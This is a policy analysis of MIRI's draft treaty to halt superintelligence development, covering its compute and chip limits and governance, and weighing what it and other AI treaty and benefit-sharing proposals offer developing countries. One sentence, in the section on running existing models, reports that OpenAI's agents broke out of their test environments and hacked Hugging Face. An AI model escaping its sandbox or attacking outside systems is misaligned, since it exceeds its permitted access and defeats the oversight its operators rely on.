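No developing country appears to have proposed a cap on AI training at the UN in 2026, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, had already drafted a full agreement that included one. MIRI thinks that artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. Its draft agreement would stop every country from building superintelligence, for decades if necessary.

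MIRI's staff have published the draft in two versions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, probably the earlier one, is on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a revised text that November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with a commentary on each of its fifteen articles. They call their numbers best guesses, expect governments to negotiate the actual agreement, and accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

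### The limits

Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce a dangerous system, so both versions limit the computing, chips and research that go into AI. They measure training in FLOP (floating-point operations), the total number of arithmetic steps in a run.

- Parties may not train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they must report the run beforehand and get approval. Monitors can then pause it.
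- Below 10²² FLOP, they need no permission.
- A lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that already exist.

Leading companies had already exceeded the top limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train, and count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

The second limit is on chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must go into a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. MIRI's *Summary* compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The modest national cluster in the earlier calculation of what the proposed UN fund could buy is the same size, so each of the Group of 77's 134 members could own one without monitoring. In August 2025, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*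 (Scher, 2025) described a draft that set the limit at eight chips, and the published commentary says it might have to return to eight.

The limits on research could matter more to a poor country than they first appear to. Parties must stop work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as the design of more efficient AI chips. They may not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. The version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website also restricts training methods "optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware", the kind of research that would most help a university with few chips. MIRI's reason is that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds a year, and if that went on, ordinary computers would eventually be enough to build something dangerous.

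Parties can enforce the agreement with sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on AI facilities. They can also use these measures against countries outside the agreement.

### What a country could train

A rule of thumb shows where a particular project would fall:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and a token is a word or part of a word. The computer needs roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the model. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion, or 4.2×10²⁰ FLOP.

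| Project | Compute (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an existing 70-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens | 4.2×10²⁰ | About 7 hours | Free |
| Train a new 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens | 7.2×10²³ | About 17 months | Needs approval |
| Train a new 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3×10²⁴ | Over 12 years | Illegal |

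The times are based on Scher and colleagues' assumption that 16 H100s take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP. Neither of the larger projects is unusual. In 2024 Meta released models of these two sizes that it had trained on about that much text.

Without asking anyone's permission, a government that wants a model in its national language could download an open-weight model of 70 billion parameters and train it on up to 24 billion tokens of local text before reaching the threshold of 10²² FLOP. That is probably more digital text than exists in most of the world's languages. The government could also build a small model from scratch, since training 8 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes just under 10²² FLOP. The small Kyrgyz speech model that a delegate described in Geneva would need far less.

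The lower ceiling for existing models affects larger projects. With approval, the same government could train the downloaded 70-billion-parameter model on at most about 240 billion tokens. It could train a new 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, but giving an existing model of the same size that much additional training would break the rules. Adapting someone else's model is usually the cheaper way to get a good one, so the draft is strictest on the route that suits poor countries best. The lower ceiling was meant to stop companies from greatly improving powerful old models, which is a fair concern, but an exception for small models would not have undermined that aim much.

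To get approval for the 8-billion-parameter model under the revised version, the government must hand over all its training code and give officials supervised access to all its data. American and Chinese inspectors must be at the facility, and either country's inspectors can refuse the run or demand changes. The developers may use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors cannot take copies of the data, but a ministry that wanted to include court records or patients' notes would still have to let foreign officials look at them.

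The 70-billion-parameter model is more than six times over the limit. Under Article II, anyone who trains beyond the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A country that built such a model to speak Amharic or Quechua would therefore count as pursuing superintelligence. A military strike would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but the government could not defend itself by explaining the model's purpose.

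The amount of training allowed without approval could also shrink. The head of the agreement's technical body can change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, and the governing council can make the change last. If training efficiency kept improving threefold a year despite the research ban, and the council lowered the 10²² threshold to match, the threshold would be 3.7×10²⁰ after three years, and even the seven-hour fine-tuning job in the table would need approval.

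Under the draft agreement, developing countries could still follow most of the Scientific Panel's cheaper route, adapting open models and building systems for single tasks. They could not build a large general-purpose model at home, and they would no longer receive better foreign models to adapt.

### The passages that offer something

The revised text has no article on benefits, assistance or technology transfer. Only the passages below leave a party with something it can use.

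| Passage | What it offers | Who or what limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | An aim to "preserve access to the benefits" of AI | Puts no duty on anyone |
| Article I | Parties alone may own large chip clusters and carry out supervised AI activities | International supervision |
| Article IV(3) | Small training runs without oversight | The council can lower the threshold |
| Article IV(4) | Exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other safe uses | The United States or China can veto them |
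| Article VI(4) | A presumption of approval for chip sales between parties | The buyer has to find a seller and pay |
| Article VI(6) | No new limits on trade between parties in other advanced chips | Leaves existing national controls alone |
| Article VI(7) | Room to replace old chips, and "modest expansion" | The council may cap world production |
| Article VII | Continued use of existing AI on monitored chips | Owners must switch off chips that inspectors cannot verify |
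| Article VIII(2) | Permission and encouragement for applied research in fields such as medicine and climate | No money |

The preamble uses the verb "preserve", and the other passages likewise let countries keep what they have. A country can keep using its existing data centres and models, and one with 16 chips can keep them. All of these passages grant permission, and none requires a party to give, lend, finance or teach anything. Scher and colleagues modelled the preamble on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but, unlike that treaty, did not give benefits their own article.

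In the August 2025 talk, Scher treated the nuclear treaty as a bargain, describing civilian nuclear power as "sort of compensation" for going without nuclear weapons. The AI draft offers something loosely similar, because a party may run existing AI models just as a nuclear-treaty state may run a reactor. But developing countries can already run AI models without anyone's permission, so the compensation would be something they already have.

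The presumption that chip sales should normally go ahead could help developing countries more, since some of them now need an American licence to import advanced chips. But it binds only the agreement's technical body, which has to approve each transfer. The United States could still refuse a licence under its own law, and Nvidia could still decline the order. The presumption also does not cover the machines that make chips. Those sales need the consent of both the United States and China, which must consider whether the buyer might later leave the agreement. In an appendix on what governments could do now, the revised version recommends keeping advanced chip development and supply chains "in a small group of countries", which is nearly the opposite of what the Group of 77 means by technology transfer.

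The exceptions in Article IV are promising for health ministries. An exception can allow a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP or give a smaller one a presumption of approval, and applied medical research is exempt from the research limits. A national language model would be harder to exempt because it is general-purpose, though a government could argue that it is one of the "other activities deemed safe".

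Under Article XIII, the technical body may test the models that parties train under the agreement, but "Parties will not gain access to AI models they did not train" unless the owner agrees. Developing countries might have expected such access. The rule protects a small country's models as much as those of the United States and China, but in practice it favours the owners of the best models, since they have more to protect.

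Leaving the agreement would also be expensive. A party must give a year's notice and, during that year, either place its large clusters and chip-making equipment under control approved by the council or destroy them. The draft provides no compensation. A government that joined to get chips and spent $50 million on a national data centre would lose the data centre if it left.

### How safe the main benefit is

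The most valuable item in the table is the right to keep running existing AI, which depends on two conditions that may not last.

The revised version of the agreement limits the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed, and sets the memory limit at 1,280 gigabytes. Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 exceeds that limit even in compressed form, so any cluster that could hold it in its chips' own memory would have to be in a monitored facility. A government could still use the model, but only on chips that foreign inspectors monitor. The inspectors' methods may include a remote switch that would let the United States and China, acting together, disable the chips if they could not verify compliance. The website version has neither the memory limit nor the remote switch.

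The other condition is that existing models remain safe to run. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the models of the time did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that if anyone trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, or do much of the work of AI research, an agreement would have to control the use of models as well as their training. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face. If governments negotiated the draft now, they would probably want some limits on running the strongest models, which would reduce the benefit of joining. Such limits might affect a country that hoped to use frontier models for scientific research, though they should not affect a clinic's diagnostic tool.

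### Rewards and penalties outside the articles

In the commentary, which gives more detail than the articles, Scher and colleagues write that security guarantees and the use of AI infrastructure for permitted purposes could help persuade countries to join. If that is not enough, they would turn to "standard tools such as economic sanctions". They also describe the right to make, own and keep using chips as a "positive incentive" to join.

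The agreement gives countries a reason to join by taking away non-members' right to buy AI chips. A university in Ghana with money and a willing seller can buy 32 H100s today. If Ghana joined the agreement, the university could still buy them but would have to declare them and accept monitoring. If Ghana stayed out, the seller would face a presumption of denial. Joining is clearly better for the university than staying out, but neither option improves on its current position.

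A poor country's imports of ordinary electronics could depend on signing the agreement, even if it had never considered training an AI model. Parties would need authorisation to sell non-members any chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology, which includes the processors in most phones and laptops and many of the chips in cars. The draft leaves unclear whether selling a finished phone counts as selling a chip.

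MIRI made its most generous offer in a later post about countries outside the agreement. It suggested giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial uses, and wrote that wealthier parties should support lower-income countries with "technical assistance and cost-sharing". The same post also proposed penalties for non-members, including import bans on their AI services, so a start-up in Lagos could lose its customers in member countries if Nigeria did not join.

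Access to the coalition's clusters would help a country with little compute of its own, but it would be rented access in the Group of 77's sense, since the members that own the clusters could presumably withdraw it. The cost-sharing appears to cover mainly the cost of the agreement itself. MIRI explains that small countries may hesitate to join because monitoring is expensive relative to their economies, and that the founding members could do much of this work in the early years. That would meet part of Indonesia's demand for "capacity before compliance", but it would not pay for data sets or power lines.

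Neither offer is in the articles of either version. An appendix to the revised text describes one possible path to the agreement. On this path, governments would pool resources so that countries could benefit from AI without a complete programme of their own, and would later invest in shared research infrastructure. Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

The draft is only a sketch, but it is too detailed for that to excuse its treatment of poorer countries. It specifies that inspectors should be able to reach a cluster from an international airport within 12 hours, and that an accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint. The drafters worked out the parts they thought would prevent superintelligence and left the terms for poorer countries to later negotiators.

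### Who decides

The two versions share nearly all their limits, but they distribute power very differently.

| Subject | Website version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting of all parties | Annual conference, one vote each | Review conference every three years |
| Council | 15 seats: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members | The United States and China, which may add others |
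| Council decisions | Mostly by majority, with no veto | Every member must agree |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Silence for 30 days counts as approval | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Exceptions for safe uses | Two-thirds of the council | The technical body, subject to either country's veto |
| Amendments | Any party can block them | The council decides alone |
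| Regular budget | All parties pay, on a scale based on the UN's | Council members pay |
| Capacity building | Voluntary contributions | No provision |

Under the version on the website, developing countries would have had real power. The conference sets overall policy, adopts the budget and elects ten of the council's 15 members "by equitable geographic representation". The draft leaves the distribution of those seats to an annex. If the annex followed the Security Council's distribution, seven of the ten would go to Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Those seven and China would form a bare majority of eight. Some of the seats would go to countries outside the Group of 77, such as Japan, so the Group could not count on winning votes. The United States could not have blocked a decision by itself.

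In the revised version, MIRI describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately consisting of the U.S. and China". Either country can veto anything the technical body does. The two may invite other parties to take part in debates, and any party may suggest an amendment, which the council "will consider" but need not adopt. Each party also gets a representative in the division that classifies research, but the council makes the final decisions there too.

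Scher and colleagues justify the arrangement by arguing that no agreement can work without the United States and China, and that an agreement can respond to new technology faster if fewer governments have to approve each change. They expect the council to admit other states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". The Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, would have a good claim to join on that basis, while Zambia would not.

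The need for speed is a good reason to let a small group adjust thresholds, but a much weaker reason to let two governments amend the whole agreement, because amendments are rarely urgent and the technical body's emergency powers already cover the urgent cases. Pakistan's foreign minister objected in the Security Council to a handful of capitals managing risks that everyone bears, and his objection could also apply to the revised version.

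The revised version also changes who receives information. In the version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, the agency keeps details of a declared training run to itself unless it finds a violation. In the revised version, the technical body passes everything it learns to the United States and China, including, for example, a ministry's report on its language model.

The revised version omits the website version's provision on capacity building. The website version ends its paragraph on the budget by giving members "the option of making voluntary contributions" for safety research, "capacity-building activities of member states including beneficial uses of safe AI", test facilities, good practices, information sharing and joint activities. The revised paragraph ends with the council members' contributions, and no other article covers capacity building.

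The deleted line would not have raised much money. Governments can always make voluntary contributions, and the UN's appeal for $3 billion shows how few may choose to. Still, it was the only mention in either version of capacity building as something the new institution might do, and it would have given developing countries a basis for asking for more. In exchange, a poor country would pay nothing towards the institution's budget under the revised version, whereas every member pays under the website version. It would pay only for its own compliance, which for a country with no large clusters might come to little more than the cost of a small agency to keep track of AI researchers.

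### The case for signing anyway

Scher and colleagues would reply that this is the wrong measure because the agreement's main benefit is survival, and an uncontrolled superintelligence would kill people in Malawi as surely as people in California. They write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%, and argue that no government would accept that risk from a nuclear power station. They expect other countries to sign once those countries understand the danger. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes a similar line and treats whether world leaders will come to believe the facts as the open question.

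The limits would also restrict the leaders in AI the most. MIRI does not formally argue this, but the revised text lists among the agreement's drawbacks that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and would hurt industry and financial markets. American companies would have to abandon the training runs on which they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars, while Lesotho would give up the right to a kind of training it could not afford anyway. In the short run, halting frontier development is one of the few policies that would stop the AI divide from widening at the top.

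A third argument might appeal more to governments that doubt the risk of extinction. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, Scher and colleagues expect that perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. Developing countries already complain that a few companies and governments hold too much power over AI, and an agreement that prevented superintelligence would protect them from a far more extreme concentration of power. MIRI says that governments may support a halt for reasons other than extinction.

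These are good reasons to want the agreement to exist but weaker reasons for a particular country to join, because the agreement would protect every country from superintelligence, including those that never sign. If the United States, China and their suppliers stopped, Malawi would be just as safe outside the agreement. The drafters evidently saw this, since they made access to chips depend on membership.

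MIRI's reasons for worrying about countries outside the agreement suggest that developing countries could ask for more in return for joining. Researchers might move to a country that had not signed, members might secretly send forbidden work there, and every non-signatory would need monitoring. If a single reckless project anywhere could be fatal, even a small country's signature is valuable to the United States and China, and so is its active help in finding hidden chips. If the coalition believes the danger is that serious, it should be willing to offer more for both.

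The claim that the leaders give up most is also doubtful, because they would stop advancing but keep what they have. The agreement caps new models below the level of DeepSeek-R1 but lets the owners of stronger models keep using them, so no other country could legally train a model to match them. This is the arrangement Pakistan would be most likely to reject. The gap would be less permanent than the one between nuclear and non-nuclear states, because anyone can download the open-weight models and chips wear out within a few years. But the strongest closed models would stay with their American owners for as long as the halt lasted, which could be decades.

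How much this matters to a government depends on how likely it thinks the catastrophe is. A government that accepts MIRI's estimate of the danger would be foolish to hold out for a data centre, but one that thinks the estimate is far too high would see an agreement that takes away some of its freedom, gives it no vote and offers it the use of chips it could already buy. Threats over phone chips might get it to sign, but they would give it little reason to help the inspectors.

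## Benefit provisions in other draft AI treaties and in benefit-sharing proposals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's revised agreement against superintelligence has no article on benefits. An older and much shorter draft, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, which Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published in 2023, has a one-sentence article (Article VII) on sharing the benefits of safe AI. Since then, other researchers have written at length about how rich countries could share AI, mostly without drafting treaty articles.

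### The compute-cap treaty

Under Article VII, each party "undertakes to collaborate in good-faith for the establishment of effective measures" under which "potential benefits from safe and beneficial artificial intelligence systems are distributed globally". "Undertakes" is as binding as "shall", but here it creates only a duty to collaborate. A government could attend every meeting, reject each proposal for a stated reason, and still argue that it had acted in good faith. The article puts the same duty on Malawi as on the United States, and it does not specify who would pay, how much, through which institution or by when.

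The article's measures have to cover the whole world, so a country would not need to ratify the treaty or accept an inspection to benefit. The treaty would enter into force soon after two states had ratified it, and in theory those two would owe the duty to every other country. Because outsiders qualify on the same terms as members, the article gives countries no reason to join.

The limits elsewhere in the draft would leave little to share. Parties must prohibit the development, possession, use and transfer of any AI system above 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta's open-weight model with 70 billion parameters is well over that limit, so a ministry that used it would have to delete its copy, and no donor could supply another. The superintelligence draft, by contrast, lets countries keep the models they have. The ban would have covered far fewer models when Miotti and Wasil wrote it in 2023. Today it would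 probably deprive developing countries of more AI than Article VII could provide.

Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft requires parties to regulate developers and users, who must show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as risk assessments and outside audits. A cluster of 16 H100 chips would reach 10²¹ FLOP in about 18 hours, so the rule would cover fairly modest university models. But each government would write its own regulations, which leaves it more policy space than an agreement under which American and Chinese inspectors must approve a training run.

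Parties would also have to test plans for stopping a dangerous project and build whatever they need to enforce the treaty. The draft offers poorer countries no help with either, but it gives them a meeting in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. A party that believed its supreme interests were at stake could leave on six months' notice, without having to destroy its data centres first.

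Some governments with AI to share might refuse to sign a treaty that obliged them to share it. Article VII is too loose to deter them much, but an article that specified a sum would.

### The conditional treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a less restrictive design. Developers could train models above a compute threshold if public AI safety institutes tested the models during training and found no unacceptable risk. If an institute found such a risk, governments would have to pause the work. Developers would also need security and management audits.

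These provisions give states no money, technology or access. Scholefield and colleagues leave global inequality out of their paper's scope because the proposals they review do not directly deal with it. They do discuss benefits as a way to attract signatories, and list three incentives that other researchers have suggested: a joint research body, a share of AI resources and technology for states behind the frontier, and trade.

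Under the trade incentive proposed by Robert Trager and others, an international organisation would certify countries that met its standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. Research cited by Scholefield and colleagues offers some support for using trade this way, finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and have means of enforcement. However, the trade restrictions would penalise a poor country for staying out without providing anything it lacked before.

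The conditional treaty would at least restrict most developing countries very little. They could keep using existing models, and only the few companies that train models above the threshold would be audited. The treaty can therefore fairly offer these countries less in return than a stricter one would.

The treaty would give developing countries little say, because the safety institutes would set the threshold and judge the models. In early 2025 Scholefield and colleagues listed seven such institutes, in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, of which only Singapore belongs to the Group of 77. They also report a suggestion for regional institutes to help states that lack the expertise to audit a model. A treaty clause that required and funded these institutes would be a useful benefit, because developing countries have asked for institutions of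 this kind and rich countries already know how to run them.

### Joint laboratories

Some proposals would allow only a single international laboratory to train certain AI models. Miotti and Wasil suggested such a laboratory in a companion policy paper, and *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes how it might work. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks. The consortium would create a mechanism to distribute the benefits of its research "equitably among participating member states", so a country would qualify by joining. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis argue that states outside the AI race would otherwise have no influence over AI and might suffer some of the worst damage from it.

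It also calls for the consortium's staff to come from a broad range of countries. But the consortium would select researchers for their expertise and put them through security checks, which could exclude many candidates from countries with few AI specialists.

Two other proposals include a similar laboratory, according to Scholefield and colleagues. In Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, a joint laboratory would handle training above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could train above 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP. Cass-Beggs and colleagues' *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024) uses levels of risk instead of numerical compute thresholds. A framework convention usually sets out general duties and leaves the details to later agreements, so developing countries that accepted one would need to make sure the agreement on benefits did not come last.

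A joint laboratory benefits Zambia only if Zambians can afford to use its models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) pays more attention to this. It describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would buy or build AI systems for people the market serves badly. Member states and development programmes would fund it jointly, and it would work with AI companies, local businesses, charities and governments to find out what people need. The paper notes that a company may restrict outside use of its model to stop rivals from imitating it, which can also block useful local services.

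Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international laboratory from their rules. Supporters of a strict cap have good reason to agree, because a model that nobody can control is dangerous no matter who trains it. But without an exemption, the laboratory would have no special technology to share.

### What countries could share

The most thorough analysis of ways to share AI's benefits is *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. Countries and companies could share the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or the money made from AI.

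| Form of sharing | Examples | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Compute, data, skilled people, training methods | The recipient can build its own systems | It can spread dangerous capability |
| Access | Cheaper subscriptions, applications, open models | Fairly easy to arrange | The recipient may depend on the supplier |
| Proceeds | Cash, a share of profits or taxes, company shares | The recipient can spend it on anything | Companies and taxpayers may refuse |

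Access can be expensive even when a service is on sale worldwide. In January 2025, ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries. A supplier can also exclude a country. At that time, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in seven UN member states, including Iran, Syria and Venezuela.

Sharing proceeds would avoid that problem, but someone would have to give up the money. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to donate part of any future profits above a very high threshold. A company might sign while such profits seemed remote, then face shareholders who wanted to keep them. Dennis and colleagues noted that OpenAI, which began with a cap on investors' returns, was reportedly planning to drop it. Governments could tax the profits and increase foreign aid, but in 2023 only five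 of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income. Developing countries therefore have good reason to want a treaty that specifies the amount to be shared.

Resources are also hard to share one at a time, because training data is of little use without chips, and chips are of little use without engineers and electricity. A benefit clause that supplied only one of these could leave the recipient unable to use it.

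The choice among the three forms depends on the purpose of sharing. Dennis and colleagues identify economic growth and development, technological self-determination, and the geopolitical aims of the countries that lead in AI as distinct purposes. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in a shorter version with the same title, write that sharing resources suits self-determination best, while sharing money may do little for it. The Group of 77 is asking for self-determination when it calls for "the capacity to shape technology". Cheap subscriptions would not meet that request, and cash would meet it only if a country could use it to buy chips and hire people.

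Dennis and colleagues also consider the objection that benefit sharing may be unnecessary because AI already spreads through the market. People in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 models, and the price of using leading models was falling. The objection is weaker under a treaty with a strict cap, which would cut off the supply of better open models.

Offers to share benefits can also be used to coerce countries. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading country could restrict trade in a technology that would have spread anyway, then offer to ease the restriction in return for signing an agreement. The superintelligence draft's rules on selling chips to non-members come close to this. A country that relies on a shared AI system could also be threatened with losing access to it. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, warn that sharing takes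 place within existing inequalities of power and may reinforce them.

### The danger of spreading capability

The main worry about sharing AI is that it could spread dangerous capabilities. A model that helps a biologist might also help someone make a weapon, and a country with more chips might enter the race to build stronger systems. The usual answer is to share the use of finished systems but withhold the means to train new ones. A developer can offer access to its model online, limit how far users may modify it, and cut off those who misuse it. Cloud companies can check that customers with donated computing time are not training risky models. This approach is a sensible precaution for the most dangerous systems, but it leaves the supplier in control, which is much of what developing countries object to.

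### The Oxford framework

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues try to build this precaution into the idea of sharing in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, published in December 2025 by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a University of Oxford research group. They define benefit sharing as fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains, and fair access to them, "under conditions of safety". Their framework has three parts: redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity building, and measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. They also set out what a country needs before it can use the help.

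A companion piece, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), describes mechanisms that came out of a workshop in Oxford that September. The piece addressed the Indian government, which was about to host the AI summit of February 2026. ("Global Majority" is its term for the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and elsewhere where most people live.)

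Its largest proposal is an AI Public Infrastructure Initiative. The workshop wanted data sets, models and connections that any country could adapt, much as any bank can connect to India's digital payment system. The first hub, an Indian supercomputing centre, would give partner countries computing credits, host models in many languages, and train officials and developers. Signatories of the summit's declaration would commit to open-weight models, culturally representative data and responsible licences.

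The workshop also proposed cheaper ways to use technology that companies own, such as patent pools, in which owners combine related patents so that others can license them as a package. Such pools have helped widen access to medicines, but they would probably achieve less for AI because companies protect their best models mainly by keeping the weights and training methods secret. For a pool to include what developing countries most want, a treaty would have to require companies to disclose this information or pay them to do so.

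Another suggestion is for experts from developing countries to lead a review of where AI has helped or harmed people there, including through surveillance and badly paid data work. A further suggestion is for countries to form coalitions around a shared need, such as compute or training, instead of dividing into North and South. That could suit the Group of 77's members, whose needs differ more than their joint statements imply.

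The framework's balance between access and safety depends on where the line is drawn, especially for open weights, which nobody can withdraw after release. The workshop proposed sharing modest, efficient models with safeguards built in from the start, an approach it called "responsible openness". A treaty with a training cap could make the line more definite, because parties could agree to publish useful models trained below the cap and tightly control anything above it. Neither of the compute-based drafts links a training cap to model sharing in this way, though doing so would require little of the parties and would give developing countries models they could keep.

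The Oxford plan is weak as a legal text because a summit declaration does not bind anyone and the workshop's summary does not say how much computing credit or training would be provided. It is more useful as a list of items a treaty clause could specify.

### A Chinese-led plan for safety rules and development funds

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* goes further in pairing restraint with help. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, which is dated November 2025 and was posted to an online research archive a year later.

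On safety, the plan calls for international monitoring of frontier models, joint rules on critical resources such as compute and chips, and an emergency system that could suspend dangerous research or halt a model's release. On development, it proposes:

- a "controllable and secure" mechanism for sharing algorithms, computing power and data
- special AI funds set up through the World Bank and regional development banks
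- bonds for AI development, and debt relief for countries that meet agreed targets
- shared public and private money for computing centres in developing countries
- long-term help with training, regulation and technical standards

It also proposes matching each country's duties to its level of development, its technology and its ability to govern AI. This resembles the "common but differentiated responsibilities" that southern civil society groups asked for in Geneva, and raises the same question about where China would stand.

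The plan's most useful feature for developing countries is a public review of whether governments keep their promises, which would cover development assistance as well as safety rules. The Group of 77 asked for something similar during the Global Digital Compact talks but did not get it. If inspectors reported on data centres and auditors reported on aid at the same annual meeting, a donor would find it harder to demand compliance while providing no aid.

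These are only recommendations, however, and they include no amounts or named donors. The plan describes a UN platform that might gradually acquire binding rules through international conventions, but it does not draft any. The word "controllable" also leaves unclear who would control the technology after a transfer. The plan criticises export controls and "technological blockades", a common Chinese complaint about the United States, but its own emergency system could also restrict the spread of technology, so recipients would want to know who could trigger it.

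### Three reasons for sharing, and the clauses they lead to

These texts often mix three reasons for sharing: fairness, persuading states to sign, and widening markets. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) separates the first two in a footnote. The fairness argument is that everyone bears some risk from AI, so everyone should share its benefits. But many international agreements work as a "deal", in which one side offers something in exchange for what it wants from the other.

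Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) make the fullest fairness argument in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*. They hold that everyone in the world has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, even if they did nothing to create it, and that an opportunity to buy it would not be enough. They base part of their case on the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement. Latin American delegates championed that provision because they thought economic development depended on access to science.

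Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that the human-rights argument has limits. It is strongest where a technology is the best available way to meet a basic need, no longer applies once people's needs are met, and does not establish who has to pay. They support it with four further arguments, including one about the luck of where a person is born and another about the shared human knowledge that inventors draw on.

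A clause based on fairness would reach every poor country, including those outside the treaty, and give the most to the people in greatest need. Rich countries would pay according to their means. If a recipient left the treaty, its hospitals would still get their share, because its people's needs would not have changed.

Benefits meant to win signatures have to go to members only, and stop if a member breaks the limits, or they will not change anyone's behaviour. Dennis and colleagues compare this to the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s, which promoted peaceful nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers. The size of the benefit would depend on how badly the other parties wanted a country's signature, so India could ask for far more than Malawi. This might even encourage a government to announce a large training project shortly before the talks to get a larger benefit.

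Its advantage is that the rich parties pay for their own safety, which is easier to defend to voters than paying out of generosity. They also have a reason to keep paying as long as they want the limits to hold.

A third kind of clause aims to widen markets by having governments help their companies sell abroad. Dennis and colleagues report that the Export-Import Bank of the United States approved nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help developing countries buy American AI. Such support has much the same strengths and weaknesses as the American AI Exports Program. Governments already offer this support without a treaty, so a clause promising it would add little.

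The clauses below illustrate the difference. None comes from an existing draft.

| Reason | A clause that would follow from it | Who would get least |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Rich parties shall pay a fixed share of their AI revenue into a fund for all poor countries | Countries that are no longer poor |
| Winning signatures | Parties that pass inspection shall receive compute and technical help, and lose both if they break the limits | Countries that no one expects to build advanced AI |
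| Widening markets | Parties shall encourage loans for buying AI systems, on mutually agreed terms | Countries that cannot repay |

How a treaty treats countries that leave or never join usually shows the reason for a benefit clause. By that test, Article VII of the compute-cap treaty is based on fairness, because it covers the whole world, while the MAGIC proposal's mechanism for members is mainly meant to persuade countries to sign. The American AI Exports Program is mostly about markets.

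A treaty can combine unconditional and conditional benefits if drafters keep them separate in the text. It could guarantee every poor country a minimum, such as training and access to safe open models, and give members that accept inspection additional compute or money. If a clause promises universal benefits at the start and attaches conditions further down, a government could ratify the treaty because of the promise and discover the conditions only when it applied for help.

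### Who wrote these proposals

No developing country's government appears to have helped write any of the treaty drafts or the benefit-sharing papers. The closest case is the World Internet Conference's plan, whose contributors include two people from the Sri Lankan government's national computer emergency team. One other contributor works for the Arab ICT Organization, which serves Arab governments, and one for a university in southern Brazil. Most of the rest come from Chinese institutes and companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, so the plan may reflect Chinese priorities more than those of the developing countries it is meant to help.

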